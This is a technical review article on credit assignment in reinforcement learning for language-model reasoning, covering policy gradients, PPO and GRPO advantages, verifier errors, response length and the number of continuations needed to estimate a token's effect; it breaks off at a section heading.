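# Credit assignment across tokens in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning: dense rewards, response length and reward errors

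## How a language model learns from one score per response

Credit assignment is the problem of determining how much each of many choices contributed to a result. The problem has existed since the start of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to get more of them. For example, when a chess program loses after sixty moves, one bad move may have lost the game, but the program can't tell which one from the result alone.

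Training language models to reason poses the credit assignment problem on a much larger scale. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers have the model write long solutions to problems with checkable answers, and reward the solutions that reach the correct answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed how much reasoning ability this can produce. A solution may run to tens of thousands of tokens, but it usually receives a single score, 1 or 0, after the last token. That score doesn't show which lines held the key idea, contained a mistake or were padding.

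The most common training methods give every token in a solution the same credit. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation, but one that works when responses are fairly short. The survey covers work up to the end of July 2026, and Zhang counts 56 methods that change how credit is assigned to the parts of a language model's output, 21 of them designed for reasoning.

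### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes any task in terms of states, actions and rewards. For a language model, the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. The response is everything the model generates for one prompt, including both the reasoning and the final answer. When the response ends, a verifier, such as an answer checker, assigns it an outcome reward, R.

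This decision process is simpler than most because the next state is always the old prefix plus the token the model chose. The only randomness comes from the model's own sampling, whereas a robot that takes the same step from the same state may slip and end up somewhere else. A researcher can therefore return to any point in a response, generate a new continuation and see how it turns out, which is far harder with a robot. Zhang cautions that feeding a prefix back in as text does not exactly restore the original run's cached computations and random-number state, so even nominally identical restarts differ a little.

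The drawback of this simplicity is that the raw signal is the same for every token in the response. The only reward, R, comes at the end, and training setups for language models normally do not discount later rewards, so the total reward that follows each token is R.

### The policy gradient

How does a score turn into a change in the model? The aim of training is to raise the expected reward J, which is the reward of each possible response y multiplied by the probability π(y) that the policy produces it, summed over all responses:

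J = Σ π(y) R(y)

The model's parameters affect π but not R, so the gradient of J (the direction in which to move the parameters to raise J fastest) is Σ ∇π(y) R(y). Nobody can compute a sum over every possible response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the standard way out. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so π ∇log π can replace ∇π:

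∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The sum has become an average, written E, over responses that the policy itself generates, and a modest number of samples can estimate an average. One more step brings in the tokens. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on its prefix sₜ, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

∇J = E[ Σₜ R ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

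This is the policy gradient. The factor ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes token yₜ more likely after its prefix. The number in front is the token's credit, which scales the update and determines whether it makes the token more or less likely. In the plain formula, the credit equals R for every token, so each token of a rewarded response gets a credit of 1 and an unrewarded response changes nothing.

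The formula is right on average but very noisy. For example, if tokens A and B are equally likely after some prefix and every continuation of either one succeeds, the choice between them makes no difference. Yet each update makes whichever token the policy sampled more likely, and these changes cancel only over many samples.

The standard remedy is a baseline, a number b that training subtracts from the reward before multiplying. It may depend on the prefix but not on the token that the policy chose there. Under that condition it leaves the expected gradient untouched, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens a add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

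E[ b ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ] = b Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) = b ∇1 = 0

In the example, a baseline of 1 makes every push exactly zero, which is what a meaningless choice deserves.

A natural baseline is the value of the prefix, V(sₜ): the expected outcome reward if the current policy continues from there. With rewards of 1 and 0 the value is simply the chance of success. Subtracting it leads to the advantage of a token, the amount by which the token raises or lowers the value of the prefix it extends. Since the next state is certain and no reward arrives along the way, the advantage takes a very simple form:

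A(sₜ, yₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem, then writes a token that commits it to a good substitution and raises the chance to 70%. That token's advantage is +0.3. If the next hundred tokens of routine algebra leave the chance at about 70%, their advantages are near zero. Lambert, following earlier theory, lists the advantage as the choice of credit with the lowest variance, provided that one can compute it accurately. This is hard because the value of a prefix is an average over all its continuations and changes whenever the policy changes, while a single response shows only how one continuation ended.

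### PPO and GRPO

Two families of algorithm dominate, and they differ mainly in what they put in place of the unknown advantage.

The older one is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, well before anyone applied it to chatbots. PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, the critic, which predicts the value of each prefix. In the most basic version, each token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Lambert illustrates this with a response that ends with a reward of 0.73 while the critic's predictions climb from 0.45 at the start to 0.73 at the end. The first token then gets credit of 0.28 and the last gets none, as the critic had already priced in the success. (Practical systems usually refine the estimate with a technique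 known as generalized advantage estimation.)

PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so it multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favors. This keeps one batch from moving the policy too far.

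The critic is the expensive component. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that it is typically about as large as the policy itself. It may also be hard to train well, since it has to make an accurate prediction at every token when only the last one receives a score. The report's answer was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without a critic. For each prompt the policy generates a group of responses, and each response's reward is compared only with the rewards of the others:

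credit of every token in response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 3 of the 8 responses in a group are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484, using the version that divides by the group size, as in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). Each token of a correct response gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each token of a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The correct and wrong responses balance, since 3 × 1.29 and 5 × 0.77 are both about 3.9.

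In this example, every token in a correct response gets a credit of +1.29, and every token in a wrong response gets −0.77. If a correct response spends 2,000 tokens on a dead end before recovering, each of those tokens still gets +1.29. If a wrong response reasons soundly until an arithmetic slip near the end, the tokens before the slip still get −0.77 each.

The group mean is a sensible baseline because 0.375 estimates the value of the bare prompt, which is the chance that this policy solves this problem. GRPO does not estimate the value at later points in the response. A minor flaw is that the mean includes the response's own reward, when a baseline should not depend on the action being judged. Comparing each response with the average of the other seven avoids this. Lambert shows that this changes the credit, before division by the standard deviation, only by a constant factor. Here the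 factor is 8/7, so a correct response gets 1 − 2/7 = 0.714 instead of 0.625.

GRPO changes how PPO calculates the advantage and keeps the rest of the algorithm. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a change only to the reward, with the same importance ratio and clipping. Developers who applied PPO to language models usually added a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The original GRPO also includes this penalty, but Lambert notes that many reasoning setups now switch it off. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and the original version also divides by response length. Both divisions have the side effect of changing how much each response counts.

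If every response in a group gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the formula gives 0/0, so the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. GRPO therefore depends on problems of moderate difficulty and groups large enough to include both successes and failures. *DeepSeekMath* generated 64 responses per question and used a learned model to supply the rewards. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

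### Where the score comes from

For mathematics, the verifier is often an answer checker, a short program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. When there is no single correct answer, as with a proof, another language model can judge the response using written instructions. A learned reward model is a network trained to output a score directly. Most such models were trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, an older practice that Lambert distinguishes from training with "verifiable rewards", where correctness can be checked. The two can overlap, as in *DeepSeekMath*, whose reward model was trained on labels that came from checking answers.

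Judging models are likely to matter more as final-answer problems become too easy. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report from the MathArena evaluation platform, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 97% on two final-answer competitions, AIME and HMMT. On such problems, every response in a group from a strong model is often correct, which leaves the model little to learn from. The report found that automated grading of proofs is accurate. It also found that models often "prove" false statements, so a judge has to catch many plausible but wrong arguments.

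Any verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that it rewards, such as a program that passes every test but fails on an input that no test covers. A false negative is a correct response that it does not reward. Ordinary design choices can cause false negatives. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured the cost of correct answers on the 2026 AIME with a parser that reads only the last line of the form "Answer: N" and never falls back on an earlier one. If a model states the right number and then garbles its last line, the parser finds no valid answer. Moon used the parser for evaluation, but the same choice arises when designing a checker for training. What counts as an error also depends on the task, since a right number reached through a faulty argument is correct if the task requires only a number but wrong if it requires a proof.

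In GRPO, an error in one response's reward also changes the advantages of the other responses in the group. If the verifier marks one of the 3 correct responses in the earlier group of 8 as wrong, the mean reward falls to 0.25. That response's advantage drops from +1.29 per token to −0.58, so training pushes the model away from a correct solution, while the other two correct responses rise to +1.73. If the verifier instead accepts one of the 5 wrong responses, four responses are rewarded and four are not, and the wrongly accepted response goes from −0.77 to +1.

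### How long responses are

*DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens. By Zhang's figures, a response to an easy school problem still takes about 500 tokens, but hard competition mathematics takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more, and DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 on the 2025 AIME. Lengths also vary widely within one exam. *DoubtLess* (2026), which tests a way of shortening reasoning, reports that under ordinary generation its model averaged 3,266 reasoning tokens on the first problem of that AIME, which it solved every time, while 13% of runs across the whole exam used their entire budget of 32,768 tokens.

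Evaluations of the strongest models allow even more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a budget of 96,000 reasoning tokens for Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and 1 million tokens for one run of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Academic training experiments often use much shorter responses. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), for example, capped training responses at 4,096 tokens. A credit-assignment method that works well at that length may not work well at 30,000 tokens.

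Even a response of 23,000 tokens gets a single correct-or-incorrect score, which GRPO turns into one number and applies to every token. It is then unclear which tokens changed the outcome, and whether training can find them without too much computation. Responses in the same group may also differ greatly in length. If a correct response has 3,000 tokens and a wrong one has 30,000, the training method has to set how much each counts in the update. Finally, if the verifier was wrong, even a perfect method of dividing credit will distribute an incorrect score, and what the model learns from it depends on the kind of error.

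## What it means for a token to deserve credit

We assume for now that the verifier is always right. Most work on dividing its score fairly among tokens starts from the advantage, under which a token deserves credit for how much it changes the policy's chance of success.

### Why advantages add up

Let s₁ be the bare prompt and T the number of tokens in the response. The advantage of token t is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Once the last token is written nothing is left to chance, so the value of the finished response is simply its reward, R. Adding up the advantages gives

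[V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + … + [R − V(s_T)] = R − V(s₁)

When the advantages along a response are added up, every value between the prompt's value and the final reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The sum is therefore the reward minus the value of the prompt, a result called the telescoping identity. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove it for any task in which the action fully determines the next state. If the environment adds randomness, the sum needs another term for luck. Their example is a lottery in which two people choose equally good numbers and only the draw makes their results differ. Text generation has no luck term because the chosen token fully determines the next prefix.

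Suppose a policy writes a correct three-token response. Its chance of solving the problem is 40% at the start, 70% after the first token and 20% after the second.

| Token | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Sum | | | +0.6 | +1.8 |

The last column shows the uniform rule, which gives every token the reward minus the value of the prompt. (GRPO's credit is an estimate of this, divided by the standard deviation.) Each of the three tokens gets the full 0.6, including the second, which nearly ruined the solution.

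### Uniform credit is noisy but unbiased

Averaged over many responses, uniform credit produces the same gradient as the true advantages. GRPO does reward wrong steps in this response, which is a common complaint about it, but training follows the average.

The telescoping identity shows why. Since R − V(s₁) is the sum of all the advantages, the uniform credit of token t has three parts:

R − V(s₁) = (advantages of earlier tokens) + A(sₜ, yₜ) + (advantages of later tokens)

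For the second token in the example, this is 0.6 = 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.8.

The earlier tokens' advantages are fixed before the policy chooses token t. They depend on the prefix but not on that choice, so they act as a baseline and add nothing to the expected gradient.

The later tokens' advantages drop out for a different reason. The value of a prefix is the average of the values it can lead to, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so at any prefix the advantages of the possible next tokens average to zero. Whatever token t is, the advantages that come after it therefore have an expected sum of zero. That leaves only the middle part:

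E[ (R − V(s₁)) ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ] = E[ A(sₜ, yₜ) ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

For example, suppose that at the second position the policy writes the bad token one time in six, and otherwise writes a good token from which it succeeds 80% of the time. The value of the prefix is then 0.2/6 + 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.7. Of every 100 responses that contain the bad token, 20 succeed and the token gets +0.6, while 80 fail and it gets −0.4, so its average credit is −0.2. The good token's average credit is +0.4. The true advantages are −0.5 for the bad token and +0.1 for the good one. The gap between the two tokens is 0.6 in both cases, and the average credits are each 0.3 higher than the true advantages because they include the first token's advantage. Like any baseline, a shift shared by all the options has no effect on average, so only the gap between the options matters.

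A harmful token can get positive credit on average. If the chance of success after the bad token were 50% instead of 20%, its average uniform credit would be +0.1. But the alternatives would average more than +0.3, so the policy would still move toward them.

Uniform credit adds variance. In the response above, the second token's own advantage is −0.5, but its neighbors add +1.1 to its credit, and a longer response has more neighbors. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tasks with rewards along the way. A token can't affect rewards that came before it, so leaving them out of its credit removes noise without adding bias. This roughly halves the reward noise on average if all the rewards are equally variable. When the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to leave out, but subtracting V(sₜ) instead of V(s₁) has a similar effect because it removes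 the earlier tokens' advantages.

The proof requires that the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses, and that the baseline doesn't depend on the response it is applied to. Under these conditions, one response per prompt is enough for an unbiased gradient estimate, as *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) shows for a baseline fixed before sampling. In practice, GRPO differs from this ideal setup because it clips updates, reuses batches, and divides by standard deviation and by length. These differences can introduce bias, but that bias doesn't come from giving every token the same credit.

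Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that adding the policy's own advantages as extra rewards for each step makes the expected update larger but leaves its direction the same as when training on the outcome reward alone. Even perfect knowledge of the advantages would therefore not change what training aims at, though it could make the estimate of the update less noisy, which may matter a great deal in practice. To change the direction, the step rewards have to measure something else, such as the chance that a different model would succeed.

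### Correct steps and useful steps

Zhang warns against treating predictive value, plausibility, information gain and causal contribution as a single quantity. Researchers use all of these to decide which tokens matter, and they are easy to confuse.

Correctness is probably the most common substitute for advantage. A step is locally correct if it follows from the text before it, but its advantage also depends on which model continues from it. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a step that only restates the question. The step is correct but makes no progress, because a capable model would have succeeded with or without it. The same model could also recover from many mistakes, so those mistakes would have advantages close to zero. A very weak model's steps also have advantages close to zero, because it fails from almost anywhere. Setlur and colleagues argue that step scores should measure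 progress and not correctness, partly because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "process reward model" for a model that judges whether steps are correct, and others for one that predicts eventual success. Correctness also becomes ambiguous after the first mistake, since a step can follow logically from a false one, so that paper labels only the position of the first error. *SCAN* (2025) examines labels made by sampling continuations of a step and checking their answers. These labels measure how well the model writing the continuations does from that step. The paper's rule marks a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so a wrong step can be labeled correct if the model sometimes repairs it.

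Does training on final answers make reasoning more correct anyway? Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that it should, under one main assumption. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of responses whose reasoning is sound. If α is greater than β, then in a large group the average GRPO credit is

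sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the mean reward is 0.6 and σ is 0.49, so sound reasoning averages +0.61 and flawed reasoning −0.61. This is the earlier argument again, applied to whole chains of reasoning. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training, using a smaller model to judge the reasoning. The trained model was more likely to produce at least one response with both sound reasoning and a right answer, for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

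The theorem depends on the gap between α and β. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer nearly as often as sound reasoning, training barely favors sound reasoning. This may have happened in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), where GRPO with an outcome reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the reasoning behind those answers still frequently contained invalid steps. Uniform credit gives an unbiased estimate of how to raise the reward, but it improves the validity of reasoning only as far as the reward depends on it.

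### Signs of success

A token can also matter as evidence. Imagine an observer who reads a response as it appears and keeps updating the odds that it will succeed. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, work out how this relates to advantage. For a given prefix, let λ be the probability of the token in responses that go on to succeed, divided by its probability in responses that go on to fail. By Bayes' theorem, the token multiplies the odds of success by λ. For λ close to 1, the advantage is then approximately

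A ≈ V(1 − V) log λ

A token with λ = 3 raises a 50% chance of success to 75%, an advantage of +0.25. The same token raises a 2% chance to about 6%, an advantage of +0.04. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the advantage is much larger when the outcome is still uncertain.

When the prefix is held fixed, a token that predicts success also causes it. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) explains that this holds when the state is fully observed, because no hidden factor can then influence both the choice and the outcome. Across different prefixes, a token can predict success without causing it. For example, "therefore" might be more common in correct responses because models write it after a good argument, even though replacing it with "so" at that point would change nothing.

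In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They took 20 responses to ten hard math problems, averaging 144 sentences, and measured the importance of each sentence in two ways. First, they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. Sentences that carried out calculations shifted these forced answers the most. Second, they let the model continue freely, 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. By this measure, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than calculations. The likely explanation is that once the model has chosen a plan, it will do the calculation anyway, so the plan decides the answer that the calculation later reveals. Twenty responses are a small sample, but the difference between the two measures doesn't depend on the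 exact ranking of sentences, because a forced answer measures the value of a prefix under a rule (stop and answer now) that the policy doesn't follow in training.

### Compared with what?

Pan and colleagues show that advantage is a causal effect. It compares the expected outcome after a given action with the expected outcome when the policy picks the action as usual. Other comparisons are equally legitimate and give different numbers. In the earlier example, the bad token leads to success 20% of the time and the good one 80%, and the policy picks the good one five times as often. Compared with the policy's usual behavior, the bad token's effect is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. Compared with the good token, it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and compared with a coin flip between the two, it is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

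In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) treat this choice as part of the definition of credit. They ask how the outcome of a particular run would have changed if some of its actions had been replaced, and average over different sets of replaced actions. The replacements can come from a random policy, a fixed reference policy or the current policy. With the current policy, the credits for a text response still sum, in expectation, to R − V(s₁), but individual credits can differ from the advantages.

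They illustrate the difference with a small game. The first move leads to one of two branches. In the "skill" branch, the last move decides whether the player wins, and in the "luck" branch, a coin flip does. A player who moves at random wins half the time in either branch, so either first move has an advantage of zero. They argue that entering the skill branch deserves more credit because it gives the player control over the result. As the player learns the right last move, the skill branch becomes more valuable and the advantage of entering it rises. Until then, advantage underrates an approach that the policy can't yet carry out. This is a limitation for reasoning, where a good method may have no higher advantage than a bad one while the model still makes mistakes in the details.

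The alternative also has to specify how long the replacement lasts. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers remove a sentence from a response, the model often repeats the idea later. Removing the sentence once might therefore have little effect even if the solution depends on the idea, so the paper also measures what happens in continuations where the idea never returns.

### Four hard cases

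The following table applies the four notions to cases where they come apart.

| Case | Local correctness | Evidence of success | Advantage | Effect against a stated alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong step that the model later corrects | Wrong | Negative if the policy often misses such errors | Equally negative; near zero if it almost always catches them | Negative or near zero against the correct step |
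| A correct step before an unrelated failure | Correct | Positive if the step was hard to find | Positive if the step helped, whatever happened later | Positive on average; zero in this response if it would have failed anyway |
| A paraphrase that changes nothing | Same as the original | None, given the same prefix | Near zero if the policy would have made the same point anyway | Zero against the other wording, perhaps large against a different idea |
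| A lucky guess | Unsupported | Strongly positive | Strongly positive | Strongly positive against a wrong guess |

In the first case, rewarding corrections with exact advantages doesn't teach a model to make mistakes in order to fix them. If an error lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.2 and a correction brings it back to 0.7, the error gets −0.5 and the correction gets +0.5, for a total of zero. The uniform rule gives both positive credit if the response succeeds, and penalizes the error only in other responses where the model doesn't recover.

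The paraphrase shows that an essential step can have zero advantage. If the policy would always make a certain point, in one wording or another, making it doesn't change the chance of success. This is why Bogdan and colleagues counted only replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original. An advantage of zero is correct for training, since there is nothing to change, but it would be misleading as an explanation of how the solution works.

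The lucky guess is the most troubling case. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and picks one of ten possible answers at random. A correct guess gets an advantage of +0.9 and a wrong one gets −0.1, so training pushes the model to give the correct answer to that problem without working it out. This credit is correct under the definition. Dividing the score better among tokens can't help, because the guess did produce the reward. Only a verifier that also checks the reasoning would score it differently.

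### When an experiment can measure a token's effect

These definitions assume that someone can find out what would have happened after a different token. According to Zhang, a token's causal credit is identified, meaning that enough data would determine it, if the researcher restores the state in which the model chose the token and specifies both the alternative token and the rule for continuing afterwards. The researcher can then measure the credit by generating many continuations with each token from that state and comparing the average rewards.

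A record of the text alone may not be enough to determine a token's effect. In Zhang's counterexample, a hidden variable Z influences what happens, and the same text records are compatible with an effect of +1/2 or −1/2. For example, suppose Z is a coin flip that the record omits. The model writes token A on heads and token B on tails, and every recorded response succeeds. If A always works but B works only on tails, choosing A over B raises the success rate from 1/2 to 1, an effect of +1/2. If B always works but A works only on heads, the effect is −1/2. Both cases produce the same records because the model never writes A on tails or B on heads.

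In a single chain of reasoning from a known model, very little is hidden, because the prefix contains nearly all the information the model uses. The counterexample matters more for pooled records, where Z might be the model version that wrote the response, and for agents whose tools have hidden states. Zhang ranks evidence in four tiers: reruns from a restored state; records combined with explicit assumptions that nothing hidden affected the choice and that each alternative had some chance of occurring; a model's estimate of what would have happened; and scores that merely predict the outcome. Any of these may be useful for training, but only the first two support a claim about what a token caused, and the second does so only if its assumptions hold.

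Pasting the text back in does not restore the state exactly, partly because computers round numbers as they add. The order of the additions therefore slightly affects the result, and that order depends on how the software batches its work.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how credit estimates change when text is fed back into a model instead of resuming from the model's stored internal state. The experiment used tokens from grade-school math solutions where the model's first choice was less than 2.7 times as likely as its second. For each token, Matteson forced either the original or the best alternative, sampled continuations (four of each in the main test) and compared the success rates. One run resumed from the stored state, a second repeated the first exactly, and a third fed the text back in. In the main test, whether a token's effect was positive, negative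 or zero differed from the first run in 15.1% of cases for the exact repeat and 33.8% when the text was fed back in. Across six setups and three models, feeding the text back in added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement.

Most of these changes were between zero and a small effect, and only 3.9% of estimates in the main test switched between positive and negative. The errors were consistent with an average of zero, so methods that average over many tokens should be largely unaffected. Picking out individual "critical" tokens is riskier. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in each run. Of the tokens selected in either the resumed or the re-fed run, 68% were selected in both, compared with 84% for the two resumed runs. Software that always adds numbers in the same order eliminated the disagreement in the one setup tested.

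Part of the added disagreement is probably ordinary sampling noise. All three runs used the same random seeds, so an exact repeat mostly reproduces the same continuations, but a tiny numerical difference can make a re-fed run produce different ones. Four continuations give only a rough estimate in any case. The result is a reason for caution about any claim, based on a handful of continuations, that one particular token determined a response, more than it is an argument against feeding text back in.

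## How the difficulty grows with the number of decisions

In long reasoning, a usable estimate of one token's effect may take thousands of continuations. The number needed depends more on how many tokens are real choices, and how often the policy gets those choices right, than on the total number of tokens.

### Where the variance comes from

When a policy answers the same problem many times, some responses succeed and others fail. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) traces this variation to individual tokens. If the verifier is exact, the difference can come only from the policy's own choices.

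The telescoping identity gives a quick derivation. The reward minus the value of the prompt is the sum of the advantages along the response. Squaring that sum produces the square of each advantage, plus products of pairs of advantages. In each pair, the later token's advantage averages to zero whatever came before it, so the products vanish on average. Only the squares remain:

Var(R) = E[ Σₜ σ²(sₜ) ], where σ²(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a)²

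Li calls σ²(s) the policy variance of a prefix. It measures how much the chance of success varies with the choice of the next token. Li's own proof goes through the response token by token and also covers tasks with random environments, where the randomness adds another term.

In the earlier example, the prefix has a value of 0.7, and the policy writes a bad token one time in six (advantage −0.5) and a good one otherwise (advantage +0.1). The policy variance is 0.25/6 + 0.01 × 5/6 = 0.05. Before the choice, the variance of the reward is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After it, the chance of success is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the variance is 0.16 in both cases. The difference of 0.05 equals the policy variance, which is the part of the reward's variance that comes from the choice of token.

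With rewards of 1 and 0, the total variance is V(1 − V), which can't exceed 0.25. If a policy solves a problem 40% of the time, the policy variances along its responses add up to 0.24 on average, whether it writes 200 tokens or 20,000. Li defines a critical fork as a prefix whose policy variance is at least a threshold τ. With τ = 0.05, a response can contain at most five critical forks on average, because five variances of 0.05 add up to the maximum of 0.25.

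The identity does not prove that the variance is concentrated at a few forks. The same 0.24 could be spread over thousands of tokens that each matter slightly. For the variance to be concentrated, most tokens must be nearly certain or interchangeable, and only measurements on real models can establish that.

### Screening for forks

Sampling continuations at every token to look for forks would be very expensive. Li derives a cheaper test from the next-token probabilities alone. The advantage of a token can be written as

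A(s, a) = (1 − π(a | s)) × (success rate after a − average success rate after the other tokens)

The second factor lies between −1 and 1, so an advantage can never be larger in size than 1 − π(a | s). A token that the policy chooses 99% of the time has an advantage of at most 0.01. Substituting this into the definition of policy variance gives

σ²(s) ≤ Σₐ π(a | s)(1 − π(a | s))² ≤ 1 − Σₐ π(a | s)²

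The right-hand side is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The model already computes the next-token probabilities when it generates text, so the test requires no extra sampling. If the policy gives one token 99% and another 1%, the bound is about 0.02, and the prefix can't be a critical fork at τ = 0.05.

Confirming a fork requires continuations or a critic, because the bound can be high even when the policy is choosing between options that lead to the same result. If the policy writes "so" half the time and "therefore" the other half, the bound is 0.5 but the policy variance is zero. For a choice between two tokens whose success rates differ by Δ, the bound is 2/Δ² times the policy variance, or 5.6 times when Δ = 0.6 and 200 times when Δ = 0.1.

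The screen can also discard prefixes that matter for learning. Suppose the policy picks a winning token 1% of the time and a losing one 99% of the time. The policy variance is only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, well below the threshold, so the screen discards the prefix even though training needs to find the winning token, which appears about once in 100 samples. Li distinguishes these "exploration" forks from "uncertainty" forks, where the policy is split fairly evenly and a few samples show both options. More generally, if a prefix has a 1% chance of success, the tokens that raise this chance by at least 0.5 can have a combined probability of at most 2% under the policy.

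### A chain in which every fork matters

Li uses a simple model, a chain of forks, to calculate how many continuations it takes to measure a good token's advantage once the token has appeared. At each fork, the policy chooses the right token with probability p. The response earns a reward of 1 only if the policy chooses correctly at every fork.

If k forks remain after the current one, the chance of success is P = pᵏ after the model chooses the right token, up from p × P before it chose. The right token's advantage is the difference, (1 − p)P.

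Now suppose we know the value before the token exactly and estimate the value after it by averaging the rewards of n continuations. Each reward is 1 with probability P, so its variance is P(1 − P). The signal-to-noise ratio is the advantage divided by the standard error of this average, and it reaches 1 when

n = (1 − P) / (P(1 − p)²)

| Forks remaining | Chance of success after the right token (p = 0.9) | Its advantage (p = 0.9) | Continuations needed (p = 0.9) | Continuations needed (p = 0.99) |
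|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.059 | 69 | 520 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.012 | 720 | 2,200 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.0005 | 19,300 | 6,500 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.000003 | 3.8 million | 17,300 |

At p = 0.9, the value before the token is 10% lower than the value after it. The estimate therefore has to be accurate to about 10%, which takes roughly 100 successful continuations. About 12% of continuations succeed with 20 forks remaining, and about 0.5% succeed with 50 remaining. A ratio of 1 is a lax standard, because the typical error is then as large as the advantage. Doubling the ratio takes four times as many continuations.

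Li points out that branching at the fork, as tree search does, has the same problem, since each branch still has to reach the end to earn a reward. Wrong tokens are much easier to evaluate because all their continuations fail. One way to avoid the problem is to estimate the value at each fork from the value at the next one, so that no single estimate has to span the whole chain. The errors in these estimates must be small relative to the value, though, since an error of 0.01 would hide an advantage of 0.0005.

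In real reasoning, a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it, so the chance of success after a wrong token is above zero, unlike in the chain. The exponential growth also assumes that p stays fixed as the chain gets longer, which makes the success rate fall sharply. If developers instead choose problems that the policy solves 40% of the time, a 20-fork problem implies p = 0.955 and a 50-fork problem implies p = 0.982. By the same formula, measuring the advantage at the first fork then takes about 690 continuations for 20 forks and 4,400 for 50. This number grows roughly with the square of the number of forks, because each fork has a smaller effect on the result. Long chains are still harder, but most of the increase in the p = 0.9 column comes from the falling success rate.

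### Forks, not tokens

The formula includes the number of forks but not the number of tokens between them. If a model writes 500 tokens of routine algebra between forks instead of 50, the required number of continuations stays the same, although each one costs more to generate. (Under uniform credit, the extra tokens can still add noise to the update, which matters when training averages over responses of different lengths.)

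In Zhang's rough figures, a competition solution has about 40 to 50 times as many tokens as a solution to a grade-school problem, but only about 7 to 10 times as many steps (20 to 100, compared with 3 to 10). The number of steps is a proxy for the number of decisions, since many steps may involve no real choice.

Zhang also warns that no universal multiplier converts length into gradient variance, because the variance depends on the baseline, on which responses the policy tends to produce, and on how the updates from different tokens correlate. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, which is hard to reconcile with the warning. The chain model supports the warning, since going from 20 remaining forks to 50 multiplies the number of continuations by 27 when p = 0.9 but only by 3 when p = 0.99.

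### Longer tasks in theory and practice

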